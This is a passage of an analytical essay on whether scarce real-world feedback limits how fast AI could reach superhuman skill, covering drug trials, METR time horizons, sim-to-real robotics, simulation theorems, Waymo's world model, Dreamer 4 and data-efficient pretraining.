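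Designing a molecule can take much less time than testing it. Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that took a few days to design molecules against the virus that causes Covid. According to PYMNTS's *Stanford AI Agents’ Lab Finds Promising COVID-19 Drug Leads in Days*, the agents produced 92 candidates, two of which bound strongly to newer variants. It takes a trial to find out whether a molecule will protect a person, because binding to a virus in a dish doesn't show that it will.

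Moderna's Covid vaccine shows how long testing can take even in an emergency. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a design in January 2020, days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The final trial began in July, with about 30,000 volunteers. The first results came in November, after 95 volunteers had fallen ill, 90 of whom had received a placebo and five the vaccine. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. A superhuman designer could have saved a few days out of those eleven months. Trials of Alzheimer's drugs take longer because patients decline over years.

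Better predictions could still save a lot of time, because roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. A system that predicted most of these failures would greatly reduce the number of trials needed, but each remaining trial would take just as long.

### Skill and direct practice

Success in business and politics depends on how other people react. Reed concludes that automating AI research won't quickly produce superintelligence in such fields. He argues that skill at a task requires practice, that AI companies lack the data for most kinds of practice, and that some of this data can't exist until buyers, voters or rivals respond. He warns that he often makes his claims flippantly, but each can be tested.

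Reed supports the claim about practice by pointing to the uneven abilities of current models. They have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, but they are not close to practising law and still lose at tic-tac-toe. He thinks their skills would be less uneven if general intelligence were growing steadily.

A large survey offers partial evidence against this. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged how models handled 6,648 kinds of job task that involve writing. The workers considered 55.6% of the answers in computing and mathematics usable without changes, so despite all their practice at programming, the models did no better there than in management, at 56.0%. The figure for law was 49.8%.

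But the workers judged how a manager would view each answer, not what happened when someone acted on it, so a plan for entering a new market could receive a high mark and still lose a lot of money. Each task also came with all the necessary information, whereas real managers have to find out what their colleagues haven't told them. The survey shows that models can use written knowledge in many fields, but not whether they could win a contract or turn a company around.

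People also enter some fields with little direct practice. Dwight Eisenhower had never commanded troops in battle when he took charge of the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942, though he had spent 27 years in the army, including work on planning, training and large exercises. A few months after the landings, American troops suffered a serious defeat at Kasserine Pass, and he replaced their commander. Related experience had prepared him well enough to lead, and he learned the rest from a few samples, including that defeat. He is a favorable example because the army chose him from many officers, and a superintelligence would have to surpass the best generals. Still, his career suggests that a good learner needs less direct practice than Reed requires.

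### Recording work that nobody has recorded

Reed doubts that any AI company has much data on which of several drone designs would help Ukraine's army most. He argues that without relevant data, even a thousandfold improvement in sample efficiency is useless.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that companies can record people at work, and that an AI could shadow the only person who does an unusual job, as an apprentice would. Reed partly concedes this in a footnote, suggesting that an AI company could build factories and hire workers to wear cameras, though he expects this to be slow and expensive. So for many jobs, the data are missing because nobody has yet had a good enough reason to collect them.

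Recordings are more limited in management than in factory work because they show what a manager decided, but the result may come much later. If a thousand managers record four months of work, the recordings won't include the outcome of any decision that takes a year to succeed or fail. Old company records can help only if they contain both the decisions and their results.

Firms may also refuse to share what they know. Forethought notes that AI companies currently attract business customers by promising never to train on their data. It suggests exclusive deals, where an AI learns from one firm's data and works only for that firm. This would protect trade secrets, but the AI would learn more slowly. A bakery chain's AI, for example, would learn from the results of the chain's own new products but not from the results of its competitors' products.

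### Data that buyers and rivals create

Reed draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices combine knowledge scattered among millions of people. Buyers reveal what they want by what they do. Reed argues that the data about a product's success don't exist until it is on sale, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator couldn't generate them. His example is *Twilight Imperium*, a twelve-hour board game. He spends weeks planning for each game, but his plans are useless within about five minutes because the other players do something he hadn't planned for.

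New Coke is a better-documented case. Before Coca-Cola changed the recipe of its main drink in April 1985, it ran taste tests with nearly 200,000 people, and most preferred the new version. The tests didn't show how people would feel about losing the old one. Thousands of angry customers phoned the company, and after 79 days it announced that the old recipe would return.

But people often react to new things much as they reacted to similar ones, so general knowledge can leave a learner with fewer options to test. GPT-5 had this advantage in Ginkgo's laboratory. Before it had access to Olsen's paper, it suggested several of the chemicals that had made Olsen's recipe cheap.

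Suppose a company has 1,000 plausible plans for a product, only one of which works, and each launch rules out half of the remaining plans. The company needs ten launches to find the right plan, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Ten launches take five years if each lasts six months and they run one after another. If experience with similar products leaves only eight plausible plans, the company needs only three launches, which take 18 months. Companies usually learn less than this from a real launch, because luck and the weather also affect sales.

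Some markets also respond quickly. Suppose 5% of an online shop's visitors buy something, and the shop wants to know whether a new page would raise this to 5.5%. A common statistical rule gives the number of visitors who must see each version:

16 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 30,000

A large shop can get that many in a day. Reed is right that these data don't exist until buyers respond, but here buyers respond within hours.

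Elections are at the other extreme. Americans have held 60 presidential elections since 1788, with different candidates, voters and issues. A campaign can test slogans in polls every day, but the polls may mislead it as the taste tests misled Coca-Cola. Opponents also make old data less useful. The mathematical guarantees of learning theory assume that the future resembles the training data, but a rival who has just lost has good reason to change tactics. Reed adds that AI may also change the tasks as companies start to use it. An archive of negotiations would therefore become outdated much faster than an archive of protein structures.

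His argument is strongest in fields where results come late and opponents adapt, but people face the same shortage of data there. No campaign manager has worked on more than a dozen or so presidential elections. An AI could become the world's best campaign manager without data from a thousand elections if it learned more than people do from the same few elections and from everything else it knows about voters.

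### Task horizons across fields

METR, the non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has compared progress in different fields by measuring time horizons. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes people, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) assumes that longer tasks are harder in a regular way. If h is the horizon and t is the length of a task, then

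odds of success = e^(β × log₂(h/t))

The constant β measures how much harder a task gets when its length doubles. METR's usual value is about 0.6. At that value, a system with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes succeeds at 77% of 25-minute tasks and 23% of 400-minute tasks. For an 80% success rate, tasks have to be about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in programming, mathematics contests and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's driving software doubled in about 20 months, while one that doubles every four months would become 32 times as long in that time.

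The driving result fits the theory that progress is slower when feedback is hard to get. Computer use fits it less well, because the horizons were short even though a developer can copy and reset an office program almost as easily as a coding task. Poor tools may be part of the reason. In one benchmark's analysis of failed attempts, more than 75% included inaccurate mouse clicks. Practice that is easy to repeat may therefore affect how fast a skill improves more than how good it is at a given moment.

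Two fields are limited evidence for this conclusion. METR's figures for Tesla came from surveys and apps that track how often drivers take over, and the car's small computer may also have limited the system's performance. METR points out that benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to practise on. The comparison therefore includes hardly any fields where feedback is expensive. It mostly leaves out the skills needed in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

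METR has not published a newer comparison of this kind. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as new models appear, still consists mainly of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and refers readers to the 2025 results for other fields. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, published in November 2026, still relies on the 2025 figures for computer use.

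Extending the comparison will be difficult, because *The Horizon Gap* (2026) finds that only a few benchmarks report how long their tasks take people. In some fields, task length may also be the wrong measure. METR leaves out benchmarks where β is below 0.25 for most models, because their longer tasks are barely harder than their shorter ones. The results of Mertens and colleagues correspond to a β of about 0.08, so a time horizon would mean little for the written job tasks they studied.

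METR has more direct evidence about feedback, drawn from software tasks. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR assessed the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

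## What simulators can and cannot replace

Slow feedback matters much less when a learner can practise in a simulator. A simulated robot hand can drop a cube a million times without anyone having to pick it up. Simulators work well for some physical skills. For others, and for nearly everything that depends on how people behave, developers need a lot of real data before they can build a useful simulator.

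### From a simulated hand to a real one

In 2019 OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Engineers first modelled the hand and the cube in a physics program, including the shape and weight of each part, how far the joints bend and how well the surfaces grip. The simulated hand then practised by reinforcement learning for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. It learned a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action from what the robot currently senses.

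No physics simulator gets friction or a loose joint exactly right, and a policy trained in only one version of the physics may come to rely on the simulator's mistakes. OpenAI's engineers therefore randomly varied the cube's size, weight and slipperiness, as well as the colours and lighting in the simulated camera images. Whenever the hand did well, the training program widened the range of variation. A policy that works in thousands of slightly different simulations has a good chance of working in the real world, even if none of them matches it exactly. The policy also had a memory, which let it adapt to the cube in the hand.

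The real hand solved 60% of cubes that needed 15 turns and 20% of the hardest ones, which needed 26. It had learned only to turn the faces without dropping the cube. An ordinary program worked out which turns to make, and sensors inside the cube measured the position of each face.

Developers still follow much the same procedure. *Dex-One2Many* (2026) describes a robot hand that learns from a single human demonstration and then practises in a simulator with varying friction and object weights. The training program also adds errors to the measured positions and sizes of objects, and delays the measurements, because real cameras are imprecise and slow. During training, a critic (the second network that GRPO omits) receives exact information that only a simulator can provide, while the policy receives only the kind of information the real robot will have. On the real robot, a separate controller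 limits joint speed and prevents collisions, and developers can change those limits without retraining the policy.

The last step is to correct the simulator with real measurements. Researchers at the University of Zurich did this with Swift, a racing drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They measured how its movements and position estimates in a few real flights differed from the simulated ones, added those differences to the simulator and trained the drone further. A few flights were enough because the simulator was already nearly right.

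Touch is harder to simulate than flight. Calculating exactly how a soft fingertip deforms takes too much computing to repeat for millions of attempts. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) instead estimates contact from the distances between surfaces, accurately enough that skills learned in simulation worked on a real five-fingered hand without further training.

### How much skill survives the move

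The loss of performance when a robot leaves the simulator, known as the sim-to-real gap, varies enormously, even between versions of the same system.

| Task and method | Success in the simulator | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing, ordinary random variation | 93.2% | 71.5% |
| Picking up and placing, guided variation | 96.8% | 92.3% |
| Stacking, ordinary random variation | 88.5% | 58.3% |
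| Stacking, guided variation | 93.1% | 85.7% |
| Taking a surgical retractor | 94% | 90% |
| Taking a surgical retractor, without a mask | 88% | 22% |

The first four rows come from *DexSim2Real* (2026), in which a large pretrained model helps choose how the simulator varies. The guided system also combines several kinds of sensor, so better variation may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the results suggest that developers do better to vary the simulator in the ways reality is likely to differ from it than to vary everything as widely as possible.

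A retractor holds a wound open during surgery. In *SimRetract* (2026), a robot takes the retractor from the surgeon's hand and keeps the wound open. After training only on simulated demonstrations, the robot grasped the tool in 45 of 50 real trials and kept the wound open in 78% of them. Removing the mask that marks the instrument in the camera image lowered the success rate by 6 percentage points in the simulator and 68 on the real robot. Without smoothing of the robot's movements, the rate fell by 8 points in the simulator and 36 in reality. A developer who looked only at the simulated results would have underestimated how much the real robot depended on the mask.

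*AffordSim* (2026) found better agreement between simulated and real results. It trained five methods entirely on simulated data, and those that did best in the simulator also did best on a real robot arm. But the best method succeeded only 25% of the time. Each task had ten trials, so its best result on a single task, 4 successes in 10, is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 12% and 74%. Simulators can probably identify methods that are much worse than the rest, but they are less reliable for determining which part of a good system matters most.

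Policies trained in simulation sometimes fail on real robots mainly for reasons other than inaccurate physics. *DEXTERA* (2026) built simulated scenes from single photographs. When movements were replayed on physical robots, 343 of 390 attempts (88%) succeeded, but three policies trained only in the simulator had average success rates of between 16% and 37% on real robots. Since the movements were mostly sound, many of the failures probably arose when a policy had to choose its own movements from real camera images.

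Simulation is most useful when it covers more situations than anyone could record. *Zero-HLM* (2026) tested a humanoid robot that had to walk to a table and handle objects there. The robot completed 43.3% of the tasks when trained on 100 simulated demonstrations, compared with 46.7% when trained on 100 real ones. The researchers then changed the robot's starting position, the table and the objects. In these new settings, a version trained on 800 simulated demonstrations with more variety succeeded 69% of the time, while the one trained on 100 real demonstrations managed 23%. The comparison favours simulation by allowing it eight times as many examples, but this is also its practical advantage, because nobody had to operate a robot to produce the extra 700.

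### Two theorems about simulators

Learning theory describes the best case, a simulator that is perfectly accurate and can start from any situation. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that the number of samples a learner then needs is of the order

|S||A| × log(|S||A|/δ) ÷ ((1 − γ)³ε²)

One sample is one simulated step. |S| is the number of possible situations, or states, and |A| is the number of actions available in each. The learner receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so the learner has to look roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. ε is the permitted error in its estimate of the total reward, and δ is the risk that the error exceeds ε.

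The learner tries every action in every state the same number of times and records in a table how often each next state follows. It then calculates the best plan from the table.

Suppose a warehouse cart can be in 1,000 positions and move in four directions. The cart needs about 17 billion samples to plan 10 steps ahead with an error of 0.5 and 99% confidence, if we use the constants in the proof. A simulator that runs a million steps per second produces them in under five hours. A real cart making one move per second would need 530 years, and someone would have to keep putting it back in the right position.

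Looking ahead 100 steps instead of 10 takes a thousand times as many samples, because the number of steps is cubed. Part of that increase comes from keeping the permitted error at 0.5 while the maximum reward rises from 10 to 100. If the error may also grow tenfold, the cart needs only about ten times as many samples. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, proved that the bound holds for errors this large, and that no method that fixes its samples in advance can do better by more than a constant factor. They also found gaps in a 2013 proof of the same limit for methods that choose samples as they go.

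The guarantee is encouraging because the number of samples doesn't grow sharply as tasks get longer. But |S||A| can be enormous. If each of a robot arm's seven joints can be in 100 positions, the arm alone has 100 trillion states, and any objects it handles add more. Practical systems use neural networks to transfer what they learn between similar states, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The table the learner builds is itself a simple simulator. If its samples come from the real world, the theorem also shows how much real data is needed to build a simulator good enough for planning. The cart's table requires about four million observations of each possible move.

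No simulator is perfect, so it also matters how fast errors grow. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, compares the total reward V that a policy earns in reality with the total V̂ that it earns in the simulator. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

ε_R is the largest error in the reward for one step. ε_T is the largest error in the probabilities of the next state, added up over all possible states. An error in the rewards grows in proportion to how far ahead the learner looks, but an error in the probabilities grows with the square of that distance.

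Suppose a simulator gets the rewards right and is correct about the next state 99.9% of the time. The chance that it is still right after t steps is 0.999ᵗ. The transition error ε_T is 0.002 because the misplaced 0.001 of probability counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it doesn't belong.

| Steps ahead | Still right after that many steps | Largest error, original lemma | Largest error, Lobel and Parr |
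|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 9.9% of the maximum reward | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 1,000% | 91% |

The original lemma's error bound reaches an impossible 1,000% because it repeatedly counts the same probability as misplaced. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the simulated future still overlaps with the real one, and they prove that no tighter bound is possible. When a learner picks its policy in the simulator, the loss compared with the best policy can be up to twice the error in the table, but never more than the maximum reward.

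Robots can nevertheless succeed at tasks with thousands of steps because these bounds describe the worst case. In Lobel and Parr's example, every step in the true environment earns a reward, but the simulator occasionally enters a state with no rewards and never leaves. In many physical tasks, the robot can correct for differences between the simulator and reality. If a cup slides 2 millimetres further than it did in the simulator, the robot sees this in the next camera image and moves its hand. The policy doesn't need the simulated future to match the real one, as long as it reacts well to the cup's current position.

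*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another version of the lemma, for simulators learned from recorded behaviour. In this version, the bound on the error also grows as the new policy departs from the recorded behaviour. A simulator built from the decisions of ordinary managers might predict fairly well the results of an AI acting like one. It would be least trustworthy for strategies no manager has tried, which are the ones a superintelligence would have to find.

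### Waymo's simulated miles

The physics of driving is predictable, but the people on the road are not. Waymo said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a newer simulator adapted from Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (also reported in Bloomberg, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 6 February 2026). It is a world model, which means it is learned from data instead of written by hand. It generates camera images and the matching measurements from the car's laser scanners.

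Engineers can change a simulated scene with a written instruction, for example to add snow. They can also move other vehicles, or replay a real trip to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. Older simulators that reconstruct a recorded scene fail if the car takes a very different route, because no camera filmed the street from that route. The new simulator generates the missing views. It can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a scene as Waymo's sensors would record it.

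Simulators help with events too rare for a fleet to record often. Genie 3 learned from an enormous collection of videos, so Waymo can use it to simulate a tornado or an elephant in the road even if its cars have never encountered either.

A simulated elephant can look realistic without moving like a real one, and Waymo has few real encounters to check it against. Waymo's announcement shows examples but doesn't measure how much the simulated practice improves driving. Waymo also acknowledges that longer scenes, such as two drivers working out who goes first in a narrow lane, take more computing and are harder to keep stable.

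### Lee and King on simulating the world

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that simulated practice can produce superintelligence. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, he argues that developers need real data to make a simulator accurate. A chess program that practises against itself is playing real chess, but driving a simulated car is different from driving a real one, and probably easier.

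Lee's driving example is a police officer directing traffic. A computer can simulate the officer's body but not the brain that determines what the officer does next. Waymo's simulator has to simplify such people, and Lee thinks this limits what the software can learn from it.

The essay's facts about Waymo are out of date. Lee probably published it in early January 2024, since it doesn't appear in Understanding AI's *Sitemap* (2023) and it describes an article near the top of that list as a week old. He wrote that Waymo didn't yet carry passengers on freeways and didn't seem to have superhuman driving abilities. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and according to its own figures, its cars now have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

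Lee underestimated how good the cars would become, but this doesn't refute his main argument. Waymo's real-world driving also grew, from 20 million miles in 2021 to nearly 200 million by February 2026, so its progress doesn't show that simulation alone was enough. Even the new world model depends on real data, though much of it comes from other people's videos instead of Waymo's cars.

Lee also imagines China's leader, Xi Jinping, asking an AI for the best way to invade Taiwan. Simulating millions of soldiers and civilians would take far too much computing. Even with unlimited computing, the AI would need data on where Taiwan's troops are, which weapons its allies have kept secret, how good morale is and whether Americans would support intervention. The AI can't deduce these facts from general principles, and China can't learn them by holding practice invasions.

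Rockets are also hard to simulate, even though they involve no enemy. Nobody can simulate one atom by atom, so engineers have to decide what to leave out, and for this they need to know how rockets fail. Lee mentions unsuitable parts, missing steps in a checklist and fuel that sloshes in its tank. SpaceX lost a rocket to sloshing in 2007. In the engineers' simulations, the control system had coped with sloshing, but they hadn't simulated it in combination with the rocket's two stages bumping into each other as they separated.

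Lee was replying to Isaac King, a reader who had commented on one of his earlier essays. In his comment on Understanding AI, King argues that the world resembles chess because it follows fairly simple rules, the laws of physics. The world allows vastly more moves, but chess also has too many to search completely, and programs learned to consider only the promising ones. Programs have also mastered StarCraft II, where players can't see everything their opponents do. King therefore sees geopolitics as a more complicated game rather than a different kind of activity.

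This is right about searching through possible moves, but it doesn't solve the problem of starting conditions. A StarCraft player doesn't know where the enemy's army is but knows exactly what every unit can do, and AlphaStar could practise the same game for thousands of years. Nobody has a list of the units in the Taiwan Strait, and the rules of American public opinion aren't written down. Knowing how particles collide wouldn't show what a particular voter believes either, although King suggests that an AI trained on enormous amounts of physics data could predict people as a side effect, since people are made of matter.

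An unsigned reply in the same discussion gives skyscrapers as a better example. Engineers simulate each design rather than watch a series of prototypes collapse. They usually get it right the first time, even if no one has built anything like it, because earlier tests and buildings have already supplied the data. The reply also points out that a superintelligence can still rely on tests, as long as it needs fewer of them than people do and carries them out quickly.

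Skyscrapers work so well partly because engineers make them much stronger than their calculations require. Engineers can't do the same with rockets because the extra material would make them too heavy. Even structures with large safety margins can behave unexpectedly when people's movements affect them. London's Millennium Bridge closed two days after it opened in June 2000 because pedestrians unconsciously adjusted their steps to its slight swaying, which made it sway more.

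The two sides ended up closer than they began. In a later reply on Understanding AI, a reader who appears to be King accepts that a superintelligence's simulations "will certainly still need external data". He expects those simulations to be much better than ours, while Lee expects data collection to remain slow. How much real data a good simulator needs depends on the task, from a few flights for Swift to many millions of miles for Waymo.

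### Which domains a computer can imitate

A domain is easiest to simulate when its rules are known, its starting conditions are measurable, few people take part, and small errors don't build up.

| Domain | Known rules | Measurable start | Few people involved | Errors stay small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skyscraper | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, thanks to safety margins |
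| Walking robot | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly, it corrects every step |
| Weather | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| City driving | Partly | Mostly | No | Mostly, the car keeps looking |
| New rocket | Mostly | Partly | In flight, but not in construction | No |
| Invasion | No | No | No | No |

One missing feature can limit a simulator. Meteorologists know the physics of the atmosphere and measure it with satellites, balloons and thousands of ground stations, but tiny errors grow, so a forecast for a particular day is nearly useless more than about two weeks ahead. More measurements help only a little, because the remaining errors keep growing. A robot avoids this problem by checking its position many times a second, but a farmer who has already planted can't make the same kind of correction.

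Unpredictable people are the most common obstacle in the fields beyond programming that matter for superintelligence. Language models could simulate them. One of Lee's readers suggested letting an AI act as the world for another AI, like the game master in a role-playing game, but pointed out that it might mistake fiction for how the world works. A company could use such a model to rehearse a negotiation a thousand times and learn to recognise common tactics, but it would still have to meet the other side to find out the lowest price they will accept.

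## Methods that learn more from each real sample

Several methods try to get more skill from limited real samples. When nobody can write a simulator by hand, an AI system can sometimes learn one from recordings and practise inside it. Other methods have the system plan further ahead, reread the same text or adapt within a single session.

### Practising inside a learned Minecraft

In the video game Minecraft, players gather materials, make tools and dig for rare items such as diamonds. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions at 20 per second. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a system called Dreamer 4 to get diamonds without playing the game during training. It learned only from recordings of 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, which paired video with the players' key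 presses and mouse movements.

Dreamer 4 is trained in three phases. First, one network learns to compress video frames, and another learns to predict the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the player's action. Together they have 2 billion parameters and form the world model. Next, the researchers add outputs that predict what the player will do and whether a task, such as making a stone pickaxe, has succeeded, so Dreamer 4 can now imitate the contractors. Finally, it practises inside the world model. Starting from a moment in a recording, it repeatedly chooses an action and the world model generates the next frame. Training then makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. Its choices also have to stay fairly close to human play, which keeps it in situations that the world model was trained on.

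A diamond is too distant a goal for this kind of practice. The discount factor is 0.997 per frame, so a reward 17 seconds away counts 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 20 minutes away counts for almost nothing. The researchers therefore give Dreamer 4 a fixed sequence of shorter tasks that leads to the diamond.

Dreamer 4 played 1,000 hour-long games of Minecraft, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron one in 29%. It got a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games, which no earlier system had done after learning from recordings alone. An older OpenAI agent rarely got further than making sticks, even though it had also learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube video. But an experienced person would find a diamond in most of those games.

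Most video on the internet doesn't show which keys anyone pressed, so Hafner and colleagues also tested how many recorded actions the world model needs. They trained it on all the video but gave it the actions for only 100 hours. On two measures of how closely its predicted images matched the real ones, it got 85% and 100% of the benefit of having every action. With 10 hours of actions, it got 53% and 75%. This is encouraging for robotics, where video is plentiful but recorded motor commands are scarce. However, the predictions covered only 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, and all the video came from the same game. The test also didn't measure how well an agent plays after practising in such a model.

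The world model also keeps track of only the last 9.6 seconds, and the items a player is carrying sometimes change for no reason. But a person who tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall, completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model.

Dreamer 4's predecessor had already found diamonds without any human recordings. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every version trained on Minecraft found them within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of its own play, though with simplified controls for making tools. Dreamer 4's advantage is therefore that it never had to act in the game while it was still incompetent, not that it needed fewer hours of Minecraft. This matters more for robots, because their mistakes can cause physical harm.

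### Planning in old Atari games

Some systems also use a learned model to decide on each move. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that turns the screen into a short list of numbers and learns to predict how each action will change them. Before it moves, it samples several actions, predicts their results and looks further ahead along the most promising ones. It then trains its policy to choose the action that the search found, without searching first. It also reexamines old recordings with its current, better model, so it can learn from the same second of play many times.

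The researchers tested it on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games from early home consoles. The program gets 100,000 decisions per game, about two hours of play. Its score counts as a share of the human advantage over random play:

(program − random) ÷ (human − random)

The program's average score was 243% and its median was 129%. It beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, but its results varied widely.

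| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Share of human advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 1,383% |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 1,244% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 118% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 29% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 4.5% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0% |

Breakout and Demon Attack alone contribute more than a third of the average. In both, the player scores constantly by hitting things. Rewards take longer to reach in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road before it earns its first point, and in Private Eye, where a detective has to search a city for clues and stolen goods. A program that never reaches a reward has nothing to plan towards, just as GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of attempts that all fail. The model helps the program learn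 from the rewards it finds, but doesn't supply the everyday knowledge that lets a person see a chicken beside a road and guess the goal.

### More from the same text

Developers of language models can simply train on the same text several times. As *q0* (2026) summarises the evidence, Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeated text stays nearly as useful as new text for up to about four passes. They fitted a formula for the amount of new text that the repeated text is worth:

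effective data = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)))

U is the amount of unique text and R is the number of passes after the first. Four passes help as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, and even an unlimited number would help only as much as one pass over 16.4 times as much.

Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, generates new training text from existing documents. The developer searches a collection for pairs of documents on similar subjects, then trains a model to write one document of each pair after reading the other. To do this well, the model has to identify what the two have in common. The model then writes new documents based on the whole collection, and the developer mixes them into the training text. For example, given a magazine article about sourdough, the model might write a recipe or a question and answer about yeast.

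Yang and colleagues tried this with models of 3 and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to 1 trillion tokens. The models did better than ones that saw the same text repeatedly. On question answering, their improvement over those models was up to about 60% of what a model gained from having 20 times more unique text. The method relies on a separate model to find similar documents, and it can't add facts that the collection doesn't contain.

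Lee and colleagues (2026) started with data that contains no language. In a cellular automaton, a fixed rule determines how each square on a grid changes based on its neighbours. They generated many such grids, each with a different random rule, and discarded those that were too regular or too chaotic. They then trained a language model to predict how each grid would continue, which required it to infer the rule from the grid's earlier states.

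After training on about 160 million tokens from the automata, the model learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Its final perplexity, roughly the number of next tokens its predictions are spread across, was up to 6% lower. The automata also helped more than a similar warm-up on ten times as much web text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, the parts that let a model use earlier tokens to interpret later ones. The model had apparently learned to find patterns in its input, which is useful for any subject.

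### Several models trained on the same data

If computing is plentiful and text is scarce, a developer can train several models on the same text and average their predictions. This helps only when the models make different mistakes. For numerical predictions, the relation is exact:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared disagreement

The disagreement is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. If two models predict 8 and 12 and the right answer is 11, their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. Each prediction is 2 away from the mean of 10, so the disagreement is 4. The mean prediction has a squared error of 1, which matches the formula's result of 5 minus 4.

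*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combines such averaging with repeated text, larger models and stronger penalties against memorising. With 200 million tokens, it estimates by extrapolation that this recipe would need 5.17 times less data than a standard one if the size and number of models were unlimited. A single model an eighth of the combined models' size could learn from them and keep 83% of the benefit of averaging. For additional training on mathematical text, the methods needed 17.5 times less data than simply continuing to train.

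200 million tokens happens to be about the number of words a person hears and reads by adulthood. The best recipe would do as much with them as the standard one does with a billion. This fivefold saving is useful, but frontier models train on at least 10 trillion tokens. If the same saving applied at that scale, models would train on 10,000 to 100,000 times as much data as a person gets, down from 50,000 to 500,000 times.

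Training many models separately takes too much compute at the largest scale, so *q0*, from June 2026, saves several versions of the model during one long training run and combines them. Each version passes on some of what it has learned to later ones, and the program learns how much weight to give each.

### Learning from one example

Unlike all of these methods, in-context learning doesn't change a model's parameters, and it needs far fewer samples. Suppose a user writes 7 October 2026 as 2026/280. A language model can then write the next day as 2026/281, because it already knows that some calendars number the days of the year. The example only has to show which familiar convention the user has chosen. If the user had assigned every day a random number, one example would teach the model only that day's number.

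The attention layers make this possible by combining information from earlier tokens into temporary values called activations, which affect everything the model writes afterwards. A single page of documentation can change how the model uses an unfamiliar programming interface for the rest of a session. One page can be enough because the model learned most of what it needs during pretraining, just as a child who already recognises animals can learn the word "zebra" from seeing one.

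But the activations disappear when the session ends, so the next user has to supply the page again. The developer can save notes for the model to reread, which takes compute each time and preserves only what somebody wrote down. Or the developer can train the model on the session, which makes the lesson permanent but usually takes many more examples.

### Counting actions in unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark measures how quickly a system learns within a session. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its design, describes puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys, and can also undo a move or click on a square, but isn't told what these actions do, what the rules are or what the goal is. The designers avoided words, numbers and pictures of familiar objects such as door keys, so most of the cues that helped people in Dubey's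 platform game are missing. Players can still use basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

Each key press or click counts as an action, but thinking doesn't. For each level, the score compares the number of actions an AI took, a, with a typical number h for people who finished that level on their first attempt:

level score = (h/a)², with h/a capped at 1.15

If a person takes 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25%. Taking 100 would score 1%, but the test stops the AI at five times the human's number of actions to save money. Later levels count for more, because they combine what the player learned in earlier ones. In a game with five levels, level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. An AI that finishes only the first three can score at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

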